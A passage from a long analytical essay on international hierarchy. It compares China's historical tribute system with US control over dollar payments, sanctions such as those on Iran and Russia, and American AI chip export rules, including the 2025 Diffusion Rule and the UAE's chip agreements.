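Power explains quite well why the neighbours deferred, but not as well why China asked for so little. Part of the reason may be that two decades in Vietnam had taught the Ming how expensive it was to govern people who did not want them, and Vietnam posed no threat comparable to the Mongols. In Lake's cost model, this combination of a high governing cost and a low loss from defection favours a loose arrangement.

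Another objection is that much of the deference was an act. Vietnamese rulers called themselves kings when writing to China and emperors when addressing their own subjects. The Japanese shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu signed himself "subject, the king of Japan" to regain the profitable tribute trade, and later Japanese elites denounced him for it. Chinese officials also made the system look larger than it was. They recorded Lord Macartney, who came from Britain in 1793 to negotiate over trade, as a tribute bearer. *Comforting Fictions* (2016) concludes that the idea of the tribute system made unequal and coercive relations between China and Korea look benevolent.

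Kang has challenged sceptics to show that China's neighbours were secretly seething. Hui cites T'aejong's complaint that he had to endure the Ming and restrain his anger. She also describes how an earlier Korean king, Kongmin, avoided a Ming envoy bringing a stone that marked Korea's lower status, and afterwards threw the stone away. Kang and colleagues, however, cite the historian Liam Kelley, who found that Vietnamese envoys passionately believed in the civilisation they shared with China and accepted their kingdom's lower place in it. Both attitudes were probably common, and some people admired Chinese culture while disliking the Chinese state.

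Rulers' insincerity is also weaker evidence against the system than it seems. *China's Hegemony*, a book by Ji-Young Lee, argues that neighbouring leaders accepted or defied China according to what helped them win legitimacy at home. But an emperor's seal could help a king against his rivals only if enough of the people whose support he needed respected it, whether or not he did himself.

### Status in place of protection

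In Lake's theory, a leader earns authority mainly by providing protection and order. China rescued Korea in the 1590s, but most tributaries went for generations without needing its army. They regularly received recognition, trade and a known place among other states. The emperor received public confirmation of his supremacy, and he often paid for it with gifts worth more than the tribute. Status was therefore part of the exchange, which an account based only on security would miss.

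Rank also determined which states sent envoys to which, how often they came and what titles they used. In 1540 it helped to end a crisis between China and Vietnam. Mạc Đăng Dung had taken the Vietnamese throne from the Lê dynasty, and the Ming had gathered an army of 100,000 on the border. Mạc and forty of his officials crawled across the border bareheaded to submit, and gave up a small piece of territory. The Ming withdrew and let his family govern at a lower rank than the Lê had held. The army clearly frightened him, but the Ming accepted a demotion when another power might have demanded a province.

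Song argues in *‘Tributary’ from a Multilateral and Multilayered Perspective* that China and its neighbours built the tributary order together. Korean envoys kept telling emperors that a truly moral ruler treats small states generously, which flattered the emperors but was also a way to hold them to a standard. The historian Chen Shangsheng notes that many tributaries set up their own hierarchies on the same pattern. Champa, for instance, paid tribute to Vietnam well into the eighteenth century.

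Only one ruler can hold the highest status, whereas a leader can protect two states at once. After the Manchu conquest of China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan each came to see itself as the true centre of Confucian civilisation. They now had grounds to dispute China's rank based on the same shared culture that had once supported it.

### How much of Asia accepted China's rank

China stood above most of the smaller settled states around it, but it also dealt with a number of states that were not below it. It usually had to bargain, fight or conquer on the steppe. Mongols captured a Ming emperor in battle in 1449, and in 1571 the Ming secured peace with the Mongol leader Altan Khan by granting him a title and trade. The Qing later brought Mongolia, Xinjiang and Tibet under its rule, which in Watson's terms was dominion or empire. It negotiated with Russia as an equal in the Treaty of Nerchinsk of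 1689.

Japan was the largest settled state to stay out of the tributary system. Its rulers accepted investiture only for parts of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and the Ming expelled it from the system in 1621. The Tokugawa shoguns, who governed Japan from 1603 to 1868, never sought investiture and set up their own ranking of neighbours, with Japan at the centre. *The Puzzle*, the opening chapter of Kang's 2010 book, nonetheless calls Japan "part of the Chinese world" for three centuries before and after Hideyoshi's war.

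Japan lost little by staying out of the tribute system, because the sea protected it and Chinese merchants kept coming to Nagasaki. From 1715 Japan made them carry trading licences dated by a Japanese era. Some Chinese merchants complained that this meant submitting to a foreign calendar, but the Qing emperor decided the licences were only commercial papers and let the trade go on.

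## Dollar payments: control through a network others depend on

Japan could stay outside China's tribute system and still trade with Chinese merchants, but a bank that the United States shuts out of dollar payments loses business around the world. Other banks stop dealing with it, including many in countries that have no dispute with it. Most of those countries never agreed to follow American sanctions, and some have openly objected to them. The United States can often make their banks comply anyway, because so many payments pass through a few banks in the United States.

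### How networks produce hubs

Political scientists call this kind of power weaponized interdependence. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that global trade and finance make countries depend on each other unequally, contrary to the liberal view that this dependence is roughly balanced. They describe finance as a network of nodes, such as banks, connected by ties. A new bank tends to connect to nodes that already have many ties, since a bank linked to a thousand others is more useful than one linked to ten. Small early leads therefore grow, and a few nodes become hubs. This can happen without anyone planning it, but it is hard to undo because many users would have to move to a rival hub at about the same time.

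A state can use a hub to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also use the hub to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Either use requires a network with one or a few hubs, legal or physical jurisdiction over those hubs, and domestic institutions that can give orders to the companies that run them. The oil market has too many buyers and sellers to have a single point of control. Much of the world's internet traffic passes through American companies, and American intelligence agencies have monitored it extensively. But the US government had few legal ways to make those companies cut off foreigners, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests. The European Union (EU) has jurisdiction over an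 important financial hub but has no equivalent of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions.

### Where American law reaches a dollar payment

A foreign bank usually makes dollar payments through an account at an American bank, called its correspondent. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* (2022) defines correspondent banking broadly, as formal arrangements between banks to provide payment services for each other. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a Belarusian fertiliser producer that sells to a customer in Azerbaijan and asks for dollars. If the price is $1 million, the payment works like this:

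1. The customer asks its Azerbaijani bank to pay, and the bank instructs its correspondent, JPMorgan Chase.
2. JPMorgan takes $1 million out of the Azerbaijani bank's dollar account.
3. JPMorgan pays Citibank, the Belarusian bank's correspondent. Both have accounts at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which moves the money from one to the other.
4. Citibank adds $1 million to the Belarusian bank's dollar account, and the Belarusian bank pays the exporter.

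The fertiliser never enters the United States, but the payment is made on the books of three American institutions. If Washington sanctions the Belarusian bank, Citibank will probably close that bank's account. Many large payments go through CHIPS, a clearing house in New York, instead of directly through the Federal Reserve. According to the South China Morning Post's *How the US uses the dollar payments system to impose sanctions*, CHIPS members, which include the Bank of China, must comply with American sanctions or risk expulsion.

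The United States also penalises foreign companies for sending forbidden payments through its banks. An Indian manufacturer shipped tobacco from India to North Korea, and its customer paid in dollars through intermediaries outside the United States. Abely and Anderson (2026) explain that the currency was Washington's only basis for regulating the sale, and that the manufacturer agreed to pay $332,500. *How can U.S. secondary sanctions as foreign overriding mandatory rules intervene* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2022) describes a case with a more remote link, in which the British Arab Commercial Bank sent dollars to a client under sanctions without using an American bank. OFAC, the US sanctions office, still applied its rules because the bank had obtained the dollars from a foreign bank, which got them from two other foreign institutions, which got them through accounts at American banks.

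Lawyers call this currency-based jurisdiction. Abely and Anderson examined 127 OFAC enforcement actions from January 2017 to January 2025 and found that about a fifth relied on it at least partly. That fifth accounted for about 60 per cent of the more than $3 billion in penalties and settlements. The legal scholar William Dodge, whom they cite, doubts that clearing a payment between two foreigners has a large enough effect in the United States to justify regulating it. None of the 15 actions that OFAC took between January 2025 and mid-May 2026 relied on the dollar alone.

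Secondary sanctions go further by threatening foreign companies that deal with a target, even if the deal involves no dollars, Americans or American goods. A German company that sells machines to Iran for euros may lose access to American banks. The United States can therefore use its control of the dollar system to discourage payments made outside it.

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries the instructions that banks send each other, such as the one in step 1, but it does not hold or move the money. A bank without SWIFT may still have a dollar account, but it has to use the account in a slower and less secure way. Even if a bank can send messages through SWIFT, it needs a correspondent to make dollar payments.

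European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a single New York bank was building. They put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid choosing between New York and London. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. SWIFT refused requests for its records during the 1990s, but after the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury issued subpoenas for them. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, which made the subpoenas hard to refuse. For several years the Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorist money. Some European politicians objected when they found out, but European governments largely came to accept the programme because the United States shared what it learned.

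### Iran in 2012 and 2018

In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions were using SWIFT. In January 2012 an American pressure group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance its nuclear programme. In February a US Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. The EU was also worried about the nuclear programme, and in March it prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, so SWIFT disconnected them. Restoring their access became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear negotiations, and the 2015 agreement provided for it.

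The United States had European help in 2012 but acted against European wishes in 2018. President Donald Trump left the nuclear agreement that May and restored American sanctions, including secondary ones. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". In August the EU extended its blocking statute to the restored sanctions, forbidding European companies to comply with them.

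European companies left Iran anyway. Total, the French energy company, gave up its share in a huge Iranian gas field after explaining that American banks were involved in more than 90 per cent of its financing. In November 2018 SWIFT again disconnected important Iranian banks, this time without an order from the EU. It said it was protecting the financial system, perhaps because the blocking statute made it awkward to cite American sanctions. Farrell and Newman suggest that Washington might have struggled to use SWIFT in 2012 if Europe had been united in opposition. By the end of 2018 Washington had used it despite such opposition, though this consisted mostly of statements and a law that companies were more willing to break than American law.

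European institutions sometimes approved this compliance. Clearstream, a European company that holds securities for investors, froze dividends owed to IFIC Holding, an Iranian state investor. The blocking statute lets the European Commission make exceptions for companies that would otherwise suffer serious harm, and the Commission made one for Clearstream. IFIC challenged the exception in court and lost, according to Tehran Bureau's *EU Court Upholds Clearstream’s Decision to Block Iranian Funds*.

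The sanctions gave the United States more control over European companies than over Iran. After 2018, Iran enriched far more uranium than the agreement had allowed, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

### What INSTEX achieved

Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, in January 2019 to keep some trade with Iran going. It was meant to match debts so that no money had to move between Europe and Iran. Suppose a German importer owes €1 million for Iranian pistachios, and an Iranian hospital owes a French company €1 million for medicine. The German importer pays the French company through INSTEX, the hospital pays the pistachio grower through a partner institution in Iran, and both debts are settled.

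The method works only if each side owes the other about the same amount. European purchases of Iranian oil ended in May 2019, when Washington cancelled its remaining waivers. Europe was then selling Iran much more than it bought, so it owed Iran too little to offset what Iran owed. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, by an early advocate of the scheme, adds that governments never found a way to supply the missing euros. Officials at finance ministries and central banks often resisted helping a project that openly aimed to weaken American sanctions, even while their ministers gave speeches about economic sovereignty.

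INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of about €500,000 of medicine for blood conditions in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, voted to dissolve it in March 2023. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) blames Iran for blocking every later proposal. An Iranian spokesman replied that the Europeans were covering up their failure to become financially independent of the United States, according to the Financial Tribune's *Europe’s Lack of Will Behind INSTEX Failure*. Bourse & Bazaar accepts that Iran was uncooperative but puts most of the blame on Europe. That seems fair, because a lightly funded company could not have replaced the oil trade even with Iran's help.

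### Russia after 2022

Europe sided with Washington again when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within days, the United States and its allies agreed to bar some Russian banks from SWIFT and imposed sanctions on Russia's central bank. Russia has a much larger economy than Iran and more trading partners, so it is a harder test of what shutting a country out can do.

The Becker Friedman Institute describes a study of what happened to banks in Russia and elsewhere after the United States placed them under sanctions. Among banks that reported any correspondents at all, the share with correspondents in each currency fell sharply:

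| Currency | Before sanctions | After sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar | 87% | 28% |
| Euro | 85% | 22% |
| Pound | 53% | 9% |

The study also measured how central the remaining correspondents were. It defined a bank's centrality as the chance that someone moving at random along the network's links would arrive at it. Ten banks account for 77 per cent of centrality in the dollar network, compared with about half in the euro and yuan networks. The combined centrality of a bank's dollar correspondents was typically about 12 per cent before sanctions and about 3 per cent afterwards. Banks that kept some access to dollars had to use chains of correspondents about a third longer to reach their main trading partners. Sanctions probably made payments slower, costlier and riskier without stopping them.

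The damage spread to banks that were not under sanctions. Foreign correspondent banks went further than Washington had asked and stopped serving other banks in Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar, apparently because they feared future penalties or the cost of checking every customer. A sanctions consultant told S&P Global that some American banks even stopped clearing dollars for Western lenders still operating legally in Russia. This form of control is efficient but imprecise, because a bank's lawyers may refuse payments that the US government would have allowed.

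Many of the affected banks turned to the yuan. In 2021 the dollar or the euro provided the shortest route from Belarusian banks to more than 80 per cent of foreign financial institutions, and the yuan almost never did. By 2025 the combined share of the dollar and euro had fallen below half, and the yuan's share had risen to about 20 per cent, more than the dollar's alone. Trade and payments continued, and Russia was still fighting in Ukraine more than three years after the invasion.

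Evasion also takes place inside the dollar system. The Treasury found that the Emirati branch of an Egyptian bank, Banque Misr, facilitated $1.8 billion in transactions for Iranian networks, according to Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks*. American banks have to monitor payments through their correspondent accounts, but a long chain of intermediaries can hide who is paying whom, so a state with jurisdiction over a hub can see many payments without always knowing who is behind them.

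### The dollar and its rivals in 2026

The dollar accounted for 52.09 per cent of the value of SWIFT payments in August 2026, the euro for 21.37 per cent and the yuan for 3.26 per cent, according to Voronoi's *Charted* (2026). Many euro payments are made within the eurozone. FXC Intelligence's *Swift global currency tracker* (2026) excludes these and puts the dollar's share at about 59 per cent between mid-2023 and January 2026, with a modest recent decline. The dollar was also on one side of about 89 per cent of currency trades in 2025, according to Bank for International Settlements figures reported by Briefs (2026).

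SWIFT data increasingly understate the yuan's use in payments, because China has its own Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS). The governor of China's central bank puts the yuan's share of global payments at 6 to 7 per cent once CIPS and banks' internal networks are included (Ding, *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*, 2026). CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan, or about $27.4 trillion, in the first ten months of 2026 (凤凰网, *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动*, 2026), already more than in all of 2025. Banks from 192 countries and regions were using it by the end of August (经济日报, *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景*, 2026).

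CIPS's total works out at roughly $135 billion per working day, while CHIPS alone handles close to $2 trillion. Hoffman (2026, *China is coming, slowly, for the dollar*) notes that CIPS traffic jumped in the spring, when the Iran war led sanctioned companies to look for a way around US restrictions, and reached a daily record in August. She calls Beijing's gain small but apparently permanent.

### Hierarchy or leverage

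In 2018 the United States decided whom European companies could trade with, although their governments denied that it had any right to. This can be called leverage. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the whole phenomenon as a way to gain a "bargaining advantage", and a company can respond to such an advantage without accepting anyone's authority. Suppose a European manufacturer earns €10 million a year in Iran and would lose €500 million a year without dollar banking. It should leave Iran if it thinks the chance of losing that access by staying is above 2 per cent, whatever it thinks of American law. A small refinery that earns the same amount in Iran but would lose €15 million a year should stay unless the chance is above two-thirds.

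Companies' behaviour fits this calculation. Total left Iran, while small Chinese refineries with little dollar business kept buying Iranian oil for years. If companies had complied because they accepted a duty to obey Washington, their exposure to American banks would probably have mattered less.

The first argument for calling this hierarchy is that the commands are routine. OFAC publishes lists and rules that apply to foreigners who had no part in making them, grants licences for exceptions and fines those who disobey. In a bargain, by contrast, the two sides negotiate and either may refuse. Banks employ large staffs to keep up with OFAC's decisions. The rules also affected governments indirectly. France received no order, but it lost control of part of its foreign policy because it could not persuade its companies to stay in Iran.

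There was also some consent. Farrell and Newman quote a 2016 French parliamentary report, which explained that Europeans tolerated American pressure because of shared democratic values and economic interests. The report warned Washington not to abuse what some saw as "a form of imperium in the domain of law". This is close to Lake's bargain, in which subordinates accept the leader's commands as long as the leader uses them for shared purposes. That bargain could describe the measures against Iran in 2012 and Russia in 2022.

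But European governments wanted those measures themselves, so the 2018 sanctions, which went against European policy, are a better test. The governments responded with a law against complying with the sanctions and a payment channel meant to get around them. This was not hierarchy by Lake's definition, because the governments rejected Washington's right to command. It also doesn't fit the version in *Indirect Rule*. European banks had good reasons to avoid offending Washington, but they did not govern their countries or owe their position to American support.

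"Control" is a better word than "leverage" for rules that apply every day in nearly every country. The United States has fairly widely accepted authority over its own banks, since few governments deny that it may tell Citibank whom to serve. Because so many foreigners need those banks, that authority gives it control abroad. This control covers far more countries than the Soviet Union's ever did, but it consists mostly of orders not to do business with listed people, companies and countries. Washington cannot use it to choose Germany's chancellor, and it has not been enough to make Iran or Russia give in.

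### How repeated use creates an outside option

Control of this kind lasts only while states would be worse off leaving the network than staying in it. Farrell and Newman expect that the more often a leading state uses its hubs against other states, the more actively those states will look for alternatives. In their example, an American decision to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers led China's government to put more effort into making its own chips. AI chips have since become a chokepoint too.

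Finance shows signs of the same reaction. The dollar's share of the world's foreign-exchange reserves was 56.70 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026), down from about 72 per cent in 2001. البلاد's *استطلاع* (2026) reports a survey in which, for the first time, more central banks planned to reduce their dollar holdings over the next decade than to increase them, as the dollar's political risks grew. Some American officials worry that aggressive restrictions could weaken the system that gives them their influence, according to Banking Exchange.

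The reserve figures probably exaggerate the change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) argues that governments are moving dollars from central banks to state banks and pension funds, not giving them up. In the correspondent data, the yuan's share of shortest payment routes outside the heavily sanctioned countries rose by only about one percentage point between 2021 and 2025. Countries that Washington has punished are building an alternative, but most others still find the dollar more convenient.

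China's system also offers less independence than its growth suggests. Banks under American sanctions lost yuan correspondents as well as dollar ones, presumably because Chinese banks wanted to protect their own dollar business. A country that moved its payments to the yuan would depend on a hub under Beijing's jurisdiction, which would be an improvement only for governments that expect to get on better with Beijing than with Washington.

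Farrell and Newman think America's European allies could damage its position more than its rivals could, because the allies already have jurisdiction over important hubs or could plausibly build their own. European companies gave up fairly little when they left Iran, so their governments had only a modest reason to pay for a new system. They would have a much stronger reason if Washington used the same methods to close a market as important to Europe as China's.

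## American AI chip rules: countries ranked by access to compute

A country that loses access to American AI chips has a worse substitute than a bank that loses its American correspondent banks, which can still make some payments in yuan. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. This gives Washington another chokepoint, which it has tried to use in several ways. In January 2025 it ranked every country by how many chips each could have, but it never enforced the ranking. It then bargained with governments one at a time, including that of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In November 2026 it began to regulate whom data centres anywhere in the world may serve.

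### Who has the compute

Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. The most quoted estimate is that the United States has 75 per cent of it and China 15 per cent. These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which added up the performance of 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Some later writers have applied them too broadly. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, uses them for all "global frontier AI compute" and dates them to 2025–26. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses similar data, warns that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds because China publishes so little about its infrastructure.

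Newer estimates from Epoch AI also put the United States far ahead, but they measure different things:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of 500 AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Country where AI compute has ended up since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Nationality of the companies that own AI compute, end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% |

The estimate of where compute has ended up relies on customs records, which show which country chips reached, while ownership figures show which company owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American companies often build data centres abroad, so a Microsoft data centre in Sweden counts as Swedish in the customs records and American in the ownership figures. The 71 per cent covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, whose combined share was 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according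 to Epoch AI. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's total.

China's real share is probably higher than 5 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), this figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's best estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (a widely used chip that serves as a unit of measurement) by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of all China's compute. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China a larger share, about 11 per cent, when measured by electricity instead of computing power, presumably because China's chips do less work per watt.

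The United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Companies and ministries elsewhere mostly use models made by others. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* lists European, Canadian, Japanese, Korean, Australian and Gulf institutions that increasingly depend on American models.

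### Hosting, owning and supplying

A country can have a large data centre on its territory but little control over it. A study of "compute sovereignty" from Oxford and Aalto universities therefore examines how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a census of nine large cloud providers, which offered AI computing from 132 clusters of data centres in 33 countries. The EU had 27 of these clusters, the United States 26 and China 22. These similar totals don't show that the three had equal computing power, because a small cluster counts the same as an enormous one. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by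 their own companies, though a few more may have had them too, because the census left out smaller local providers.

Weighting projects by investment gives a better idea of who runs the big facilities. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to autumn 2024. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, American companies' share of the investment was 56 per cent. Across all projects, domestic companies operated 11 per cent by value and Chinese companies 5 per cent. Another 36 per cent had no identified operator, so all these shares could be too low.

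The operator's nationality matters because governments can give orders to their own companies abroad. If an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia, Malaysia has jurisdiction because the building is on its territory, but Washington can also tell the company which customers to refuse. Richardson and colleagues call this a jurisdictional hook. They caution that a legal claim gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim and the company cooperates.

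Many governments now pay for "sovereign AI" to avoid this kind of dependence. According to Epoch AI, such projects made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies own most of them. Several American companies sell sovereign AI products. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these give buyers more control over infrastructure and data but often only rearrange their dependence.

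Even countries that own and run their data centres usually fill them with American-designed chips. Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics processors at 88 per cent. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export controls also cover items made abroad with certain American technology or software. A chip made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia by a Malaysian company may therefore still require permission from Washington. But the United States does not have full control over the supply of these chips, because it depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines to make them.

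### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on who could have AI chips. It was meant to keep advanced AI away from hostile users while supplying it to countries and companies that accepted certain security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule.

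The rule divided the world into three groups. The top group was the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy chips without a national limit. The bottom group was the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, which could buy almost none. Every other country, including some American allies, was in the middle group and faced a cap. Poland and Portugal, both in NATO, were in this group, as were 15 other members of the EU.

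The cap used a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. The limit for each country was 790 million until the end of 2027, so it worked out at

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

There were several ways to get more:

| Route | Limit, in H100s | Main condition |
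|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 a year for each buyer, outside the cap | Notice to the US government |
| Ordinary licences | About 50,000 for the whole country | A licence for each sale |
| Agreement between governments | About 100,000 for the whole country | The country aligns its export controls and technology security with American ones |
| Approved local company | About 320,000 in one country by the end of 2027 | Security standards for buildings, networks, staff and suppliers |
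| Approved cloud company from the top group | 7 per cent of its AI compute in any one middle-group country | At least three-quarters of its AI compute stays in the top group |

The largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, Colossus, belonged to the American company xAI and had 200,000 chips. A middle-group country that relied on ordinary licences could have bought a quarter as many H100s over three years. To get more, its government could have copied American export policy, its companies could have accepted American inspection, or it could have let an American or allied cloud company own the chips.

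The Diffusion Rule came closer to a formal ranking of all states than any other American policy in this history. As in China's tribute system, one government assigned the ranks, and higher ranks brought better trading rights. But China mainly required ceremony from the states it ranked, while the United States asked governments to change their laws.

Chip companies stood to lose sales under the ranking, and several partners resented their place on it. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Ereli argues that the underlying idea survived, since both administrations treated access to chips as something for the United States to grant or withhold.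 Both did claim that power, but they used it differently. Under a published ranking, a country at least knows its limit and how to raise it, whereas the terms Washington negotiates with each country separately depend more on what that country can offer.

In January 2026 the United States loosened its rules even for the bottom group. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, moved some chip sales to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register limit total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. If Nvidia sold a million of one model at home, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The Chinese buyer also has to prevent unauthorised users from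 reaching the chips remotely.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent American chips. The bureau had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy chips that Chinese companies could not, and let one of them train models on the chips from Beijing. Epoch AI describes the practice as generally permitted at the time. Chinese companies came to dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

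The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended this freedom on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The rule also covers companies whose parent is headquartered in one of these places. The bureau decides applications case by case, and it exempts systems that recommend products or videos on shopping sites and social media.

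A significant volume is anything above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. A Malaysian data centre could rent 500 H100s (7.9 million TPP) to a Chinese company without a licence, but it would need one to rent out 1,000 (15.8 million TPP). Splitting the 1,000 between two sites would make no difference if the sites share their work over a network, because the bureau adds linked data centres together, according to Morrison Foerster. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

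The rule also covers chips that buyers already have. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if the data centre bought the chips years earlier. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion to China. There is some evidence of diversion through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the gap is consistent with smuggling. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list after consulting the State Department or the president's national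 security adviser.

Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, do not need these licences if the exporter reports the sales. The exemption makes sense as a precaution, since the US government can punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. But a Malaysian company now needs permission to buy chips that Microsoft can install in Malaysia without a licence. The easiest way for Malaysia to get a new AI data centre is therefore to let Americans own it, which would widen the gap between the compute Malaysia hosts and the compute it controls.

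The bureau also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system. These measures are aimed at governments as well as companies. Malaysia has no treaty duty to stop Chinese companies from using American chips, but it could lose market access if it does not help stop them.

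The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. This suggests that the White House sees access to chips as a matter of foreign policy as well as licensing.

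Southeast Asian governments had presented themselves as neutral. Wen says their willingness to do business with both Washington and Beijing was part of the region's appeal to investors (*US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, 2026). Yet within days of the rule, Malaysia said its data centres had to comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with it to break other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with the United States (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026).

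Malaysia told its companies to obey the American chip rules, whereas in 2018 the EU had at least forbidden its companies to obey American sanctions on Iran. Malaysia did this even though Chinese customers matter far more to its data centres than Iran did to most European firms. On Lake's economic scale, Malaysia's relationship with the United States is an economic zone limited to one product. However, Malaysia's early statements do not prove that it enforces the rules, and a government that wants more chips has every reason to sound cooperative.

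### What the UAE gave and received

The UAE made concessions over several years and gained greater access to American chips. Much of the bargain concerned G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 had used equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies. American officials worried that chips sold to G42, or what its engineers learned from them, would reach China.

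Under American pressure, G42 agreed to remove its Huawei equipment, and by early 2024 it had sold its shares in Chinese companies, including the owner of TikTok. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed a security agreement that both governments had helped shape. G42 had effectively sided with the United States in AI before it got most of the chips it wanted.

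In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the two governments signed a framework for cooperation on AI. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to stop anyone diverting AI chips. It also promised to match data centres at home with investment in data centres in the United States. In return, it was to get a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus, and American companies would largely operate it. Press reports described a preliminary plan for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

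Chip deliveries lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, about a third of what the reported plan would have given it each year. Microsoft had also received licences to bring chips into its own data centres in the UAE. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, later announced that a first batch had arrived under the partnership.

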